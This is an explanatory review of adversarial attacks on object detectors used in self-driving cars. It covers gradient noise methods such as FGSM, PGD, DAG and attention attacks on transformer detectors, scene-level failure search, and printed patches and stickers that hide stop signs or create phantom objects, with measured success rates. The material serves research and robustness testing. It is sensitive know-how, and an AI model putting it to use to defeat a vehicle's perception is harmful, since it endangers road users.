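# Scene-level and pixel-level attacks on object detectors in autonomous driving

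## What does it mean to attack an object detector?

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving vehicles run detectors inside the perception module, the part of the driving system that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of the objects around the car. An adversarial attack is a deliberate choice of input that makes the detector's list wrong. Pixel-level attacks alter the image itself, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. Scene-level attacks alter the scene in front of the camera, such as where an object stands, which way it faces, or where the light comes from. Szegedy and colleagues described pixel-level attacks in 2013 for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Attacks on detectors came later and are harder,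 because a detector has to find objects as well as name them.

The rest of the driving system uses the detector's list to predict where each road user will go and to plan a path around them. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), which presents an attack using posters styled to look like road surface, notes that detection errors build up through both steps.

### From image to boxes

A detector produces many candidate boxes and discards nearly all of them. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller et al., 2022) breaks the process into four steps. First, a neural network extracts visual features from the pixels. Second, the detector proposes regions that might hold an object. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN use a small extra network to pick promising regions, while one-stage detectors such as RetinaNet treat every box in a dense grid as a candidate. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels,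 Faster R-CNN has 1,000 candidates and RetinaNet has 163,206. Third, the detector adjusts the edges of each candidate and scores it for every class and for "background", meaning nothing of interest. YOLO, a family of fast one-stage detectors used heavily in driving research, also computes an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and multiplies the class scores by it. Fourth, the detector removes duplicate boxes.

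The detector discards candidate boxes using two thresholds. The confidence threshold removes boxes whose scores are too low, and the overlap threshold removes duplicates, since several boxes usually land on a single object. Overlap means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two equal boxes are offset sideways by a third of their width, they share two thirds of a box's area and cover four thirds, so their IoU is 0.5. Non-maximum suppression, the standard routine for removing duplicates, ranks the boxes of each class by confidence and works down the list, deleting any box whose IoU with a more confident one exceeds the overlap threshold. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a recent defence for driving detectors, sets the confidence threshold at 0.3 and the overlap threshold at 0.4, and describes both as common settings.

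Engineers choose these thresholds, and an attacker can exploit the choice. If the score threshold is between 0.25 and 0.35, an attack that lowers a stop sign's score from 0.35 to 0.25 removes the sign from the list of detections, although the network's output has barely changed. Lowering the threshold would bring the sign back, but Wu and colleagues show that it would also let in spurious background boxes, which have low scores too.

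To grade a detector, researchers compare its final boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the true objects. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for sorting detection errors, gives the usual rule. A detection is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5, and each true object can match only one detection. (Duplicate removal instead uses IoU to compare two predictions with each other.) Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and tends to lower precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is mean average precision, or mAP, the standard summary score. Since the introduction of COCO, a large public benchmark of labelled photographs,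 researchers have commonly also averaged this score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### Misses, wrong labels and phantoms

mAP hides which kind of error occurred, and for a vehicle that matters a good deal. A detector can miss an object that is present and in view, so that no box above the confidence threshold marks it. It can misclassify the object, with a box in the right place and the wrong class on it. Or it can invent an object where there is only road. The categories in *TIDE* are finer and include duplicates and badly placed boxes, which have the right class but an IoU with the true object of only 0.1 to 0.5. Whether a badly placed box counts as a failure depends on who is counting. Wu and colleagues count it as a successful attack, along with misses and misclassifications, and leave invented objects out of their scope.

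A detector can miss an object for several reasons, and its output alone does not show which one applies. Miller and colleagues describe how this can happen. There may be no candidate box that covers the object, or the detector may move a good candidate off the object when it adjusts the box's edges. The classifier may score every good candidate as background or as another class. Duplicate removal may also delete a correct box in favour of a more confident box in a worse position. They also found that errors that look like bad placement come mostly from the part of the detector that assigns classes. An attacker can target any of these steps.

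The test for whether an attack succeeded depends on the failure the attacker wants. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines success for three kinds of attack. A vanishing attack succeeds on an object if the detector found it in the clean image but no box covers that place in the attacked image. A mislabelling attack succeeds if the box stays roughly where it was and its class changes to one the attacker chose beforehand. A fabrication attack succeeds on an image if the attacked version has more boxes than the clean one. This last rule is crude, because an attack that erases a real car and adds a phantom one leaves the count unchanged and is scored as a failure. The other two rules count only objects that the detector found before the attack, so objects it would have missed anyway cannot inflate the success rate.

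### What the attacker can change, and what they know

Surveys usually sort attacks into digital and physical. In *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a review of risks to robots and vehicles, digital attacks perturb pixel values and physical attacks modify objects or scenes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that this distinction has a practical basis, because a digital attack runs under exactly the conditions for which the attacker computed it, whereas a physical attack has to work despite colour changes from printing, shadows, rotation and changing brightness.

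Physical attacks can change either the surface of an object or the arrangement of the scene. An attacker can change a surface with a sticker, paint or a projected pattern. The best-known example is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to fool a model. A patch is still an array of pixel values, but it is printed and reaches the detector through the camera. Changing the arrangement of the scene doesn't require a special pattern on any object. Examples include a van parked in front of a crossing, a low sun behind a cyclist, and a camera tilted down a few degrees. Light can belong to either category, since projecting a computed pattern onto a stop sign changes its surface, while the height of the sun is part of the arrangement.

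An attacker can target the image file, the surface of an object, or the arrangement of the scene. For a car on the road, the image file is the hardest to access. Wu and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot modify the image stream or perturb every pixel. This seems right, since anyone who can rewrite camera data inside a moving car has simpler ways to cause a crash.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none of this knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained parameters. White-box access is useful because it lets the attacker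 compute the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. An attacker without this access can compute an attack on their own detector and hope it also works on the target. Few real attackers have full access, and NIST says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

### One formula for pixels and scenes

Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, found a way to write pixel attacks and scene-level attacks as the same problem. A list of d numbers, μ, defines an environment E_μ. The model under attack, A, receives whatever that environment produces and earns a score Q, which is high when the model does its task well. Then μ is a failure when

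Q(A, E_μ) ≤ ε, with every number in μ inside its allowed range.

The experimenter sets the threshold ε. What separates the two kinds of attack is what μ stands for.

| | Pixel attack | Scene-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| μ | noise added to an existing image | a description of a scene |
| d | height × width × colour channels | 8 |
| Input to the model | the image plus μ | the image that a renderer makes from μ |
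| Q | lead of the true class over the best wrong class | highest confidence for the true class |
| ε | 0 | 0.3 |

Hamdi and colleagues wrote the pixel column for classifiers, which fail when a wrong class scores at least as high as the true one. A pixel attack on a detector keeps μ as noise but takes Q from the scene column. Hamdi and colleagues' scene-level experiment used YOLOv3, a 2018 version of YOLO, on rendered images of a single object in an open urban space. For a car, the scene counted as a failure if the highest "car" score was 0.3 or less.

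This Q is a crude measure. It does not check that the box overlaps the car, so a confident "car" box on an empty patch of wall would count as a success for the detector. It also does not distinguish a miss from a misclassification, because the score for "car" can be low whether the detector draws no box or labels the box "boat". Nor does it count objects that the detector invents. These limitations are tolerable with one object per image. A street with ten cars would need a score for each car and an overlap test, which the formula allows because the choice of Q is open.

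The two columns differ greatly in how many numbers an attacker can adjust, and this affects how the attacker can search. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has three values per pixel, so μ contains 921,600 adjustable numbers. The SADA scene has only eight: the camera's distance and two angles, the light's two angles, and the amounts of red, green and blue in the object's colour. Trying ten values of each scene parameter would take 100 million renderings, but a sparse sample covers the space fairly well, and Hamdi and colleagues used only 20,000 per class. Even if a pixel attacker could only move each number up or down by one fixed step, the count of possible images would have more than 277,000 digits. Blind sampling is hopeless in a space that large, which is why gradients matter so much to pixel attacks.

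An engineer can also interpret the eight numbers. If they show that the detector fails when the camera is high and the light is behind the object, she can act on that, whereas she would learn very little from a list of 921,600 noise values.

Access is more complicated in scene-level attacks because μ affects the detector only through the renderer. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector cannot compute how Q changes with the angle of the light unless the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it also outputs how the image changes with each parameter. Hamdi and colleagues treated both the renderer and the detector as black boxes.

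### Small changes and plausible scenes

The formula so far has a hole in it. If μ could be any noise at all, a pixel attacker could turn a photograph of a pedestrian into a photograph of an empty road. The detector would report no pedestrian, and it would be right. A pixel attack therefore needs a budget, a limit on the size of the change, which keeps the true answer fixed while the detector's answer moves. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the attacker looks for noise δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) while the size of δ, written ‖δ‖, stays within the budget. (They call the budget ε as well. It has nothing to do with the ε in SADA.)

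There are three usual ways to measure that size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L0 is the number of pixels that changed. In the main attack that Chow and colleagues tested, the L∞ change was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They require small changes because heavy distortion routinely misleads models, so a failure under it proves little.

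None of this applies to scene-level attacks, because the renderer makes a new image each time and there is no original photograph to stay close to. Rotating a car by thirty degrees changes one number in μ but nearly every pixel on the car, so a pixel budget would rule out the changes we want to study. A tight budget on μ would not work either, because it would exclude serious faults that appear only after large changes, such as when a detector finds cars from behind but misses them from the side. Instead, the scene must be one that could occur, and a person looking at the image must still be able to find the object. This plausibility requirement is much harder to specify than a budget.

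Hamdi and colleagues limit each parameter and require the adversary's scenes to match the full set of failures within those limits, a condition they say serves "to prevent unrealistic attacks". It is hard to see how the matching condition helps, since the adversary must include even a strange scene if it lies within the limits and the detector fails on it. Realism therefore depends on the limits and the renderer. Limits on single parameters still allow strange combinations and settings. The SADA objects included boats, aeroplanes and dining tables, all in the same urban scene, and many of the views that defeated YOLOv3 were from above, where a car's camera would seldom be. For a vehicle, the natural source of limits is its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive itself, though even that does not rule out every odd combination.

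### Attackers and testers

NIST defines an attack that makes a system produce wrong outputs as a "deliberate interference" with it. Much of the work on scene-level attacks, however, studies failures that nobody causes deliberately, such as a sunset blinding a camera. The D in SADA stands for "diagnostic", and Hamdi and colleagues present their adversary as a tool for finding systematic faults before deployment. Someone who wants to cause a crash and an engineer who wants to prevent one can both search for μ with Q ≤ ε, and the engineer's use of the search is called failure discovery.

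Attackers and testers need different things from an attack. An attacker needs one failure that they can cause at a particular place, using things they can carry, park or paint, and that persists as the car approaches. They can't control the weather, so they can use it only if they can wait for the right conditions. A tester can vary the weather freely in a simulator and usually has white-box access because the detector belongs to their own company. They want to know what share of possible scenes makes the detector fail and how often a car will meet such scenes. Pixel noise computed against a model almost never arises by accident, but awkward viewpoints and bad light are common on long drives, so a tester concerned with ordinary traffic has good reason to start with scene-level attacks.

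An attacker and a tester can draw different conclusions from the same result. YOLOv3 scored 0.3 or less on about 46% of the randomly drawn SADA scenes, with no adversary involved. An attacker would learn only that the target is easy. A tester would have to find out whether the detector is that bad or the limits on μ allow too many scenes that no car will ever meet.

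## How does a pixel attack make a detector miss an object?

Training a detector means adjusting its network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its boxes, classes and scores are from the right answers. The images stay fixed during training. A pixel attack instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image until the detector's output is wrong.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual training loss into parts for a box's class, its objectness, and its position and size. An attacker builds a new loss, L, from the same parts and lowers it. To hide a car, the attacker can use the objectness or the confidence of the boxes around it as L. To make the detector label the car as a boat, the attacker uses the training loss with "boat" entered as the correct class. If any error will do,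 the attacker uses the training loss with its sign reversed.

### One signed step

The gradient of L with respect to the image, written ∇L, has one entry for every pixel value, positive where raising that value would raise L. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, delivers all 921,600 entries for an image of 640 by 480 pixels in a single backward pass. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses only their signs:

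x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L)

The attacker changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever lowers L. An L∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker has no reason to change any of them by less.

Suppose an image has only three values, 120, 64 and 200, and the detector's confidence L for "car" is 0.50. The gradient of L has entries +0.02, −0.01 and +0.005 per step on the 0 to 255 scale. With ε = 8, the attack shifts each value by 8 in the direction that lowers L, giving 112, 72 and 192. The expected change in confidence is −8 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005) = −0.28, which would lower the score to 0.22. If the confidence threshold is 0.3, the detector would no longer report the car.

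In a real image, each gradient entry is far smaller, but there are far more of them. If all 921,600 entries had a size of 0.00000005, the same step would still lower the score by about 0.37, because every change pushes the score down. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.0004, because its changes ignore the gradient and their effects mostly cancel out.

### Repeated steps inside a budget

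The gradient changes over the course of the step, but the estimate of −0.28 assumes that it stays the same. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that a typical network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of small cells, each with its own gradient, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens further away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If δ is the noise so far and α the step size, then

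δ_next = clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

The clip is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's nearest edge. A common setting is a budget of ε = 8, a step size of α = 2 and ten steps. A pixel that starts at 120 and decreases at each step reaches 112 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 112. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves back up.

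Pixel attacks do much more damage when they run for several steps. Nguyen and colleagues tested TOG, a family of gradient attacks by Chow and colleagues, with a budget of 10/255. The version that accepts any error reduced YOLOv3's mAP by 15% in one step and by 60% in ten, although the total amount of noise was nearly the same. The version that makes objects vanish reduced mAP by 39% in ten steps.

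### Many boxes at once

An attack on a classifier has to change only one answer, but a detector usually has several good candidate boxes for each object, and the object disappears only when all of them fall below the confidence threshold. Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes on a car score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. On the clean image, duplicate removal keeps only the 0.9 box. If an attack lowers that box's score to 0.2, the detector still finds the car, because duplicate removal now keeps the 0.8 box instead.

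The candidates can also change during the attack. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, the noise alters the features from which the network proposes regions, so the attacked image may produce new candidates that the attacker never considered. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) adds that the loss is more complicated because it includes both location and confidence. Lu and colleagues found that a tiny change to a single photograph made Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign, although they thought that resizing inside a detector might also break up adversarial patterns. When they confined the noise to the sign, the detector labelled the sign a vase.

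### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, dealt with the problem of many boxes by attacking thousands of them together. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), works like this on Faster R-CNN:

1. Loosen duplicate removal among the proposed regions by raising its overlap threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. The average number of proposals per image goes from about 300 to about 3,000.
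2. Keep the proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a confidence above 0.1 for its class. These are the targets.
3. Give every target a wrong label. One random reshuffling of the classes serves for the whole image, so all cars might become sheep.
4. For each target that the detector still classifies correctly, take the score of the true class minus the score of the wrong one. The loss L is the sum of these differences.
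5. Compute the gradient of L and scale the step so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Move the image by that amount in the direction that lowers L.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no target has its correct label, or for at most 150 rounds.

The attack still works when the detector proposes new boxes on the altered image because the targets in step 1 are dense. Almost any new box will lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already made the detector misclassify, and the error tends to carry over. Xie and colleagues tested this by varying the number of proposals, and the attack grew stronger as the number rose.

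DAG has no projection step, but the noise stays small because the steps are small and the algorithm stops early, after 40 to 50 rounds on average. In its usual form, DAG produces more wrong labels than misses because most of the labels it assigns are other objects. Using "background" as the wrong label for every target would turn it into a vanishing attack.

On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 object classes, DAG reduced the mAP of four versions of Faster R-CNN from 59–72% to 2–6%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the noise before adding it to the images, the version that had fallen from 58.70% to 3.61% scored 58.33%, so the damage came from the arrangement of the noise, not its strength.

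### Noise from one detector on another

Xie and colleagues also measured how well the noise transfers from one detector to another. They used Faster R-CNN detectors with either a ZF or a VGG feature extractor, and R-FCN, a different two-stage design. The table gives mAP in per cent, and the years are those of the training photographs.

| Noise computed on | ZF, 2007 | ZF, 2007 and 2012 | VGG, 2007 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
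|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 78.06 |
| ZF, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 75.87 |
| ZF, 2007 and 2012 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 74.68 |
| VGG, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 74.79 |

The noise transfers well between the two ZF detectors, lowering the score from 58.70% to 13.14% in one direction. Across architectures, it lowers the score by only two to five points. The 13.14% result probably overstates the transfer somewhat, because the larger training set contains all the photographs in the smaller one. When Xie and colleagues used two ZF detectors with no training images in common, noise from one still reduced the other's score sharply, from 58.70% to 30.41%.

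How well noise made for one network works on another seems to depend more on the feature extractor than on the task. Noise from a segmentation network (one that labels every pixel) with a VGG extractor reduced a VGG detector from 68.88% to 56.33% on a smaller test set, while noise from a ZF detector reduced it only to 66.63%. Adding together noise from different networks also strengthens the attack. The sum of one ZF and one VGG pattern reduced R-FCN to 67.25%, a larger drop than the two patterns' separate drops combined.

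### Attacks on duplicate removal

Daedalus attacks non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. It shrinks the candidate boxes until they barely overlap, so the step keeps them all and the detector returns many densely packed false boxes. The errors are mainly false detections, but a real car can also count as missed if none of the shrunken boxes covers enough of it. In an evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues cite, Daedalus needed more than 600 queries to the detector per attack, while DAG needed 50 to 100. Nguyen and colleagues also describe an attack by Shapira and colleagues that creates so many boxes that removing duplicates takes too long, which delays the detector's output to the rest of the driving system.

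### Transformer detectors

Many recent detectors have no duplicate-removal step for an attack to target. DETR, the Detection Transformer, passes image features through an encoder, which is a stack of attention layers. In each layer, every position in the image is updated with information from the others, weighted according to the content. A decoder then produces a small set of boxes directly from the encoder's output. DINO, a successor to DETR, is considerably more accurate and uses information from only a few other positions to update each one.

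Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, applied FGSM and PGD to DETR using only the class part of the loss, and found it highly vulnerable on both COCO and KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car. The strongest results so far come from Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, who left the boxes and classes out of the loss. Their attack runs the detector on the clean image and marks the positions inside the detected objects. It then uses PGD to find noise that disrupts the attention weights at those positions. The simplest version pushes all the weights towards the same value, so that every position on a car receives the same average of the whole image.

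With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, this attack reduced DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97. Its best variant reduced a large version of DINO from 56.8 to 1.44. Random noise within the same budget only reduced the two detectors to 39.9 and 56.2. The most accurate detector in the experiment, a DINO with more than a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 11.56 under the attack. Attacks that don't target attention can also cause large drops. Jayasundara and colleagues quote 4.1 for DETR and 7.3 for the large DINO under AFOG, a 2025 attack that uses an ordinary detection loss.

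Nine years of better detectors have brought little protection against an attacker with white-box access, but noise now transfers less well from older detectors to newer ones. According to the figures that Jayasundara and colleagues collect, DAG noise from an older detector leaves DETR at 28.6 and the large DINO at 50.7, even with twice the budget. Noise still transfers well between transformer detectors. Their own noise, computed on DETR, reduced a smaller DINO from 49.2 to 12.19, although the two compute attention differently. Both use the same ResNet-50 feature extractor, which may explain part of this. Nazeri and colleagues also found that noise transferred well among versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN. A manufacturer that builds on a public feature extractor may therefore be giving attackers a good substitute for its own detector.

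Weak transfer may not protect a detector from an attacker who can run many iterations. GARSDC, a black-box method in the same comparison, lowered DETR's score to 6.0 with more than 3,000 iterations.

### Open-vocabulary and bird's-eye-view detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and GLIP learn from images paired with text and find whatever objects a written prompt names. Nguyen and colleagues tested them, along with many older detectors, using EBAD, an attack that computes noise on several detectors at once. With a budget of 10/255, Grounding DINO lost 4% to 9% of its mAP, while versions of Faster R-CNN that were not used to compute the noise lost 12% to 23%. With random noise alone, Grounding DINO lost 2% to 3%, so a good part of its loss did not depend on the attack's design.

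Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer detectors may be more robust. Their data support this for transferred noise, but the general claim looks too optimistic because EBAD is a weak attack. When computed directly on DETR, it reduced mAP by only 8%, whereas the attention attack later reduced mAP by 98%. Grounding DINO builds on DINO, and I would be surprised if it withstood a strong white-box attack.

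In these tests, the noise reduced detection accuracy most for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. This matters particularly for driving because a pedestrian far down the road appears that small in the image. When the noise came from two older detectors, the larger Grounding DINO lost about 12% of its mAP on small objects and 1.5% on large ones.

Bird's-eye-view detectors merge the images from all of a car's cameras into one overhead map and place 3D boxes on it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked two of them in *RESBev*, using nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras. They used PGD with budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and averaged the results. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, fell from 51.8 to 28.2 on the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. BEVFusion, which adds LiDAR, fell from 70.9 to 51.1.

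Zhuo and colleagues also blacked out one, two or four of the six cameras. This lowered the average score to 29.8 for BEVFormer and 52.4 for BEVFusion, so barely noticeable noise did about as much harm as losing whole cameras. The LiDAR data, which the attack did not alter, may have kept BEVFusion's score from falling further.

### Access to the vehicle

In a pure pixel attack, the attacker has to rewrite the frames between the camera and the detector, either on the car's own computer or on the link that feeds it. They have to do this late in the image processing, because JPEG compression and rescaling can remove much of the adversarial noise, as in experiments cited by Lu and colleagues. To cause the near-total failures described above, they also need the detector's parameters.

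Pixel noise is computed for a single frame, and the next frame arrives within a tenth of a second, so an attacker who recomputes the noise each time must work quickly. On an older graphics card, Nguyen and colleagues needed about 0.9 seconds per image to run ten steps of TOG against YOLOv3 and nearly 4 seconds against Faster R-CNN. Some attacks take only 0.05 seconds, so computing time alone does not rule out an attack on live video. Lu and colleagues called their own success on a single image "of no practical significance" and then looked for patterns that keep working as the camera moves, which must be far more visible.

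A tester with white-box access can use PGD to search for an image within a given distance of a real one that makes the detector fail. A failed search doesn't rule out such an image, because the attack may have been too weak, as EBAD was on DETR. PGD tests the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how often a car will miss a pedestrian in ordinary sensor noise, which does not follow the gradient. DETR lost 41 points to computed noise and about two to random noise of the same size.

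## Do optimised patterns still work on the road?

An attacker who prints a pattern on a stop sign can't control the light, or the distance and angle from which a car's camera records it. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any computed pattern could keep working as these conditions changed.

### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made the sceptical case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed stop signs from a car, cut the signs out of 100 of the pictures, and used three attacks to compute noise against an early YOLO detector. The noise was far stronger than usual. A single signed step changed each pixel value by 51 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the prints are small, this is like photographing a real sign from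 a few metres away.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| One signed step | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated signed steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (an optimiser that looks for a small change) | 34% | 33% |

The rows are hard to compare directly, because the detector often missed the clean sign too. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, use a measure that corrects for this, called attack gain:

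attack gain = failure rate with the attack − failure rate on the same views without it

At 0.5 m, the detector missed 71% of the prints altered by repeated steps and 35% of the clean ones, a difference of 36 percentage points. At 1.5 m, it missed 73% of the altered prints and 72% of the clean ones, a difference of one point. The miss rate for altered prints therefore rose slightly with distance, while the effect of the noise almost disappeared.

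This detector was poorly suited to the test because it found so few clean signs at 1.5 m that even a perfect attack could have lowered detection by only 28 percentage points. Still, the noise lowered it by only one point, and Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that fine patterns blur away at a distance. A smaller experiment with 30 signs supports this explanation. Noise computed against a sign classifier was coarser and remained more effective at a distance. One signed step of this noise lowered detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m.

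They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. In one run, the detector called an altered sign a sports ball for two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. Otherwise, it detected altered and clean prints about equally well. They argued that a car could therefore ignore the occasional error by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

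Their attack had weaknesses, some of which they acknowledged. It lowered every number in the detector's output, including many unrelated to the stop sign. It also computed the noise for one picture at a time, so the calculation did not favour patterns that would work from other viewpoints. They ended by asking whether anyone could build a pattern that fools a detector under most viewing conditions.

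### Averaging over many views

Soon afterwards, Anish Athalye and colleagues proposed a method for doing this with classifiers, called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

E[L(t(x, p))], averaged over random transformations t.

Here t(x, p) is the scene x with the pattern p in it, after a random change of size, rotation, perspective or brightness. L is the attacker's loss, such as the detector's confidence in "stop sign". The attacker can't compute the average over all possible views, so each step of the search draws a few at random. The attacker computes the gradient for each view, maps it back onto the surface of the pattern, averages the results and updates the pattern.

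Averaging makes the pattern larger and more visible, partly because fine detail is lost when the distance changes. Suppose neighbouring pixels change by +8, −8, +8 and −8. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers two of them, and the changes average to zero. If a whole block of pixels changes by +8, the average is still +8.

The same change can also help the attacker in one view and hurt in another. Suppose that brightening one spot by one step lowers the score by 0.010 in the near view and raises it by 0.009 in the far view. The average benefit is 0.0005, a twentieth of what the attacker would get with only the near view. Most fine adjustments cancel like this, so the attacker has to make large changes to the few features that affect the score in the same direction in both views.

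In a second paper five months later, Lu and colleagues answered their own question with a version of this method that used real video in place of random transformations. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and marked the corners of the sign in five frames from each. They then looked for one pattern that minimised

Φ(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ max_b s(b, i)

where N is the number of frames and s(b, i) is the "stop sign" score of box b in frame i with the pattern pasted in. The maximum matters because the detector needs only one good box to find the sign. They took 12 of the videos for the search and kept the rest for checking and testing. Adding a penalty for straying from a normal stop sign changed the look of the pattern, but it did not produce a small one.

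They made three patterns, and all three worked almost perfectly when pasted into video. Faster R-CNN found the clean sign in every frame, but found the altered signs in only 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past it, with an ordinary stop sign nearby for comparison. The first pattern had a gain of about −7 points, so the detector found it more often than the ordinary sign. The second had a gain of about 6 points, and only the third, which was much more garish, had a large effect, with a gain of 36 points.

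Adding up their counts for the third sign shows where it worked:

| Distance | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 75 of 89 frames | 37 of 85 frames | 41 points |
| Medium | 43 of 51 frames | 11 of 51 frames | 63 points |
| Near | 13 of 69 frames | 6 of 69 frames | 10 points |

The ordinary sign was 20 inches across and the attack sign 30, which made the ordinary one harder to see from far away, so the true gain at long range is probably higher than measured. At short range the coarse pattern mostly failed, especially with the sky behind the sign, where the detector found it in 48 of 51 frames. The fine noise in the first paper had the opposite problem, losing its effect as the camera moved away.

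Simple image processing had similarly uneven effects. Halving the image's resolution and enlarging it again let the detector find all ten signs it had missed because of noise computed for a single picture, but very few of those hidden by the multi-view patterns. Lu and colleagues hypothesise that small noise works by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which any disturbance disrupts, while a large pattern contains shapes the detector can recognise. This is consistent with the results.

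The dispute was partly about what counts as fooling a detector. Evtimov and colleagues had altered stop signs so that a classifier gave them the wrong label, but they cropped each frame to the sign before classifying it. When the sceptics ran Faster R-CNN on the same signs, it detected them reliably.

### Stickers that hide a sign and posters that imitate one

Small stickers mostly failed in the second set of experiments, even when the changes inside them were extreme. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, had more success using stickers that covered 20% to 25% of a stop sign. One main change was to the loss, which also rewarded differences in the features inside the network, before the detector draws any boxes. The other was to compute the pattern on signs in a realistic roadside setting, mounted on a pole, because they had noticed that a detector uses the background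 to decide what an object is.

They filmed the sign with phones and counted the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed it. The stickers worked at distances up to 25 m and angles up to 60° from head-on. By their account, an earlier attack called ShapeShifter altered the whole sign except the word "STOP" and reached 12 m and 15°. The stickers' average success was higher at 20–25 m (89%) than at 10–15 m (70%), and higher from 60° (83%) than from straight ahead (60%).

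These are raw success rates, so they include frames in which YOLOv3 would have missed an unaltered sign anyway. This probably matters little for the angles, since Zhao and colleagues also filmed the unaltered sign and found that detection did not fall much from the side. But they also say that the detector gets better as the camera approaches, so such misses may account for part of the 89%. Even so, a car that detects the sign only in the last ten metres may not be able to stop in time.

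The same team made 60 cm posters that make the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign or a person. The posters worked best close up, with over 98% success at 5–10 m on a cloudy day. In sunshine, success fell quickly beyond 15 m, which the team attributed to reflections. Each poster had one pattern nested inside another, with the inner pattern designed for near views and the whole poster for far ones.

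### How much of the effect is just covering the object?

A patch also hides part of whatever it sits on, and many patch experiments don't control for this. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did so in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* by pasting plain grey, plain white and random-noise patches of the same size onto the middle of each object. The table gives the remaining mAP on COCO, in per cent.

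| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.10 | 52.53 | 56.19 |
| Grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| White | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| Optimised (AdvAD) | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

Plain white paper is the fairest of the three baselines because it did the most harm. Compared with it, the optimised pattern lowered the score by a further 30 points on YOLOv5, 16 on Faster R-CNN and 20 on SSD, an older one-stage detector. AdvAD optimised the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, so the loss on SSD shows that the attack transfers to a detector it was not optimised on. Including SSD in the optimisation lowered the average score across the three detectors by less than one further point.

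Attack gain compares the patched object with the bare one, so it counts the harm from covering the object as part of the attack. That is reasonable for measuring how dangerous the patch is, but a comparison with a plain patch is needed to show whether the attacker had to optimise the pattern at all.

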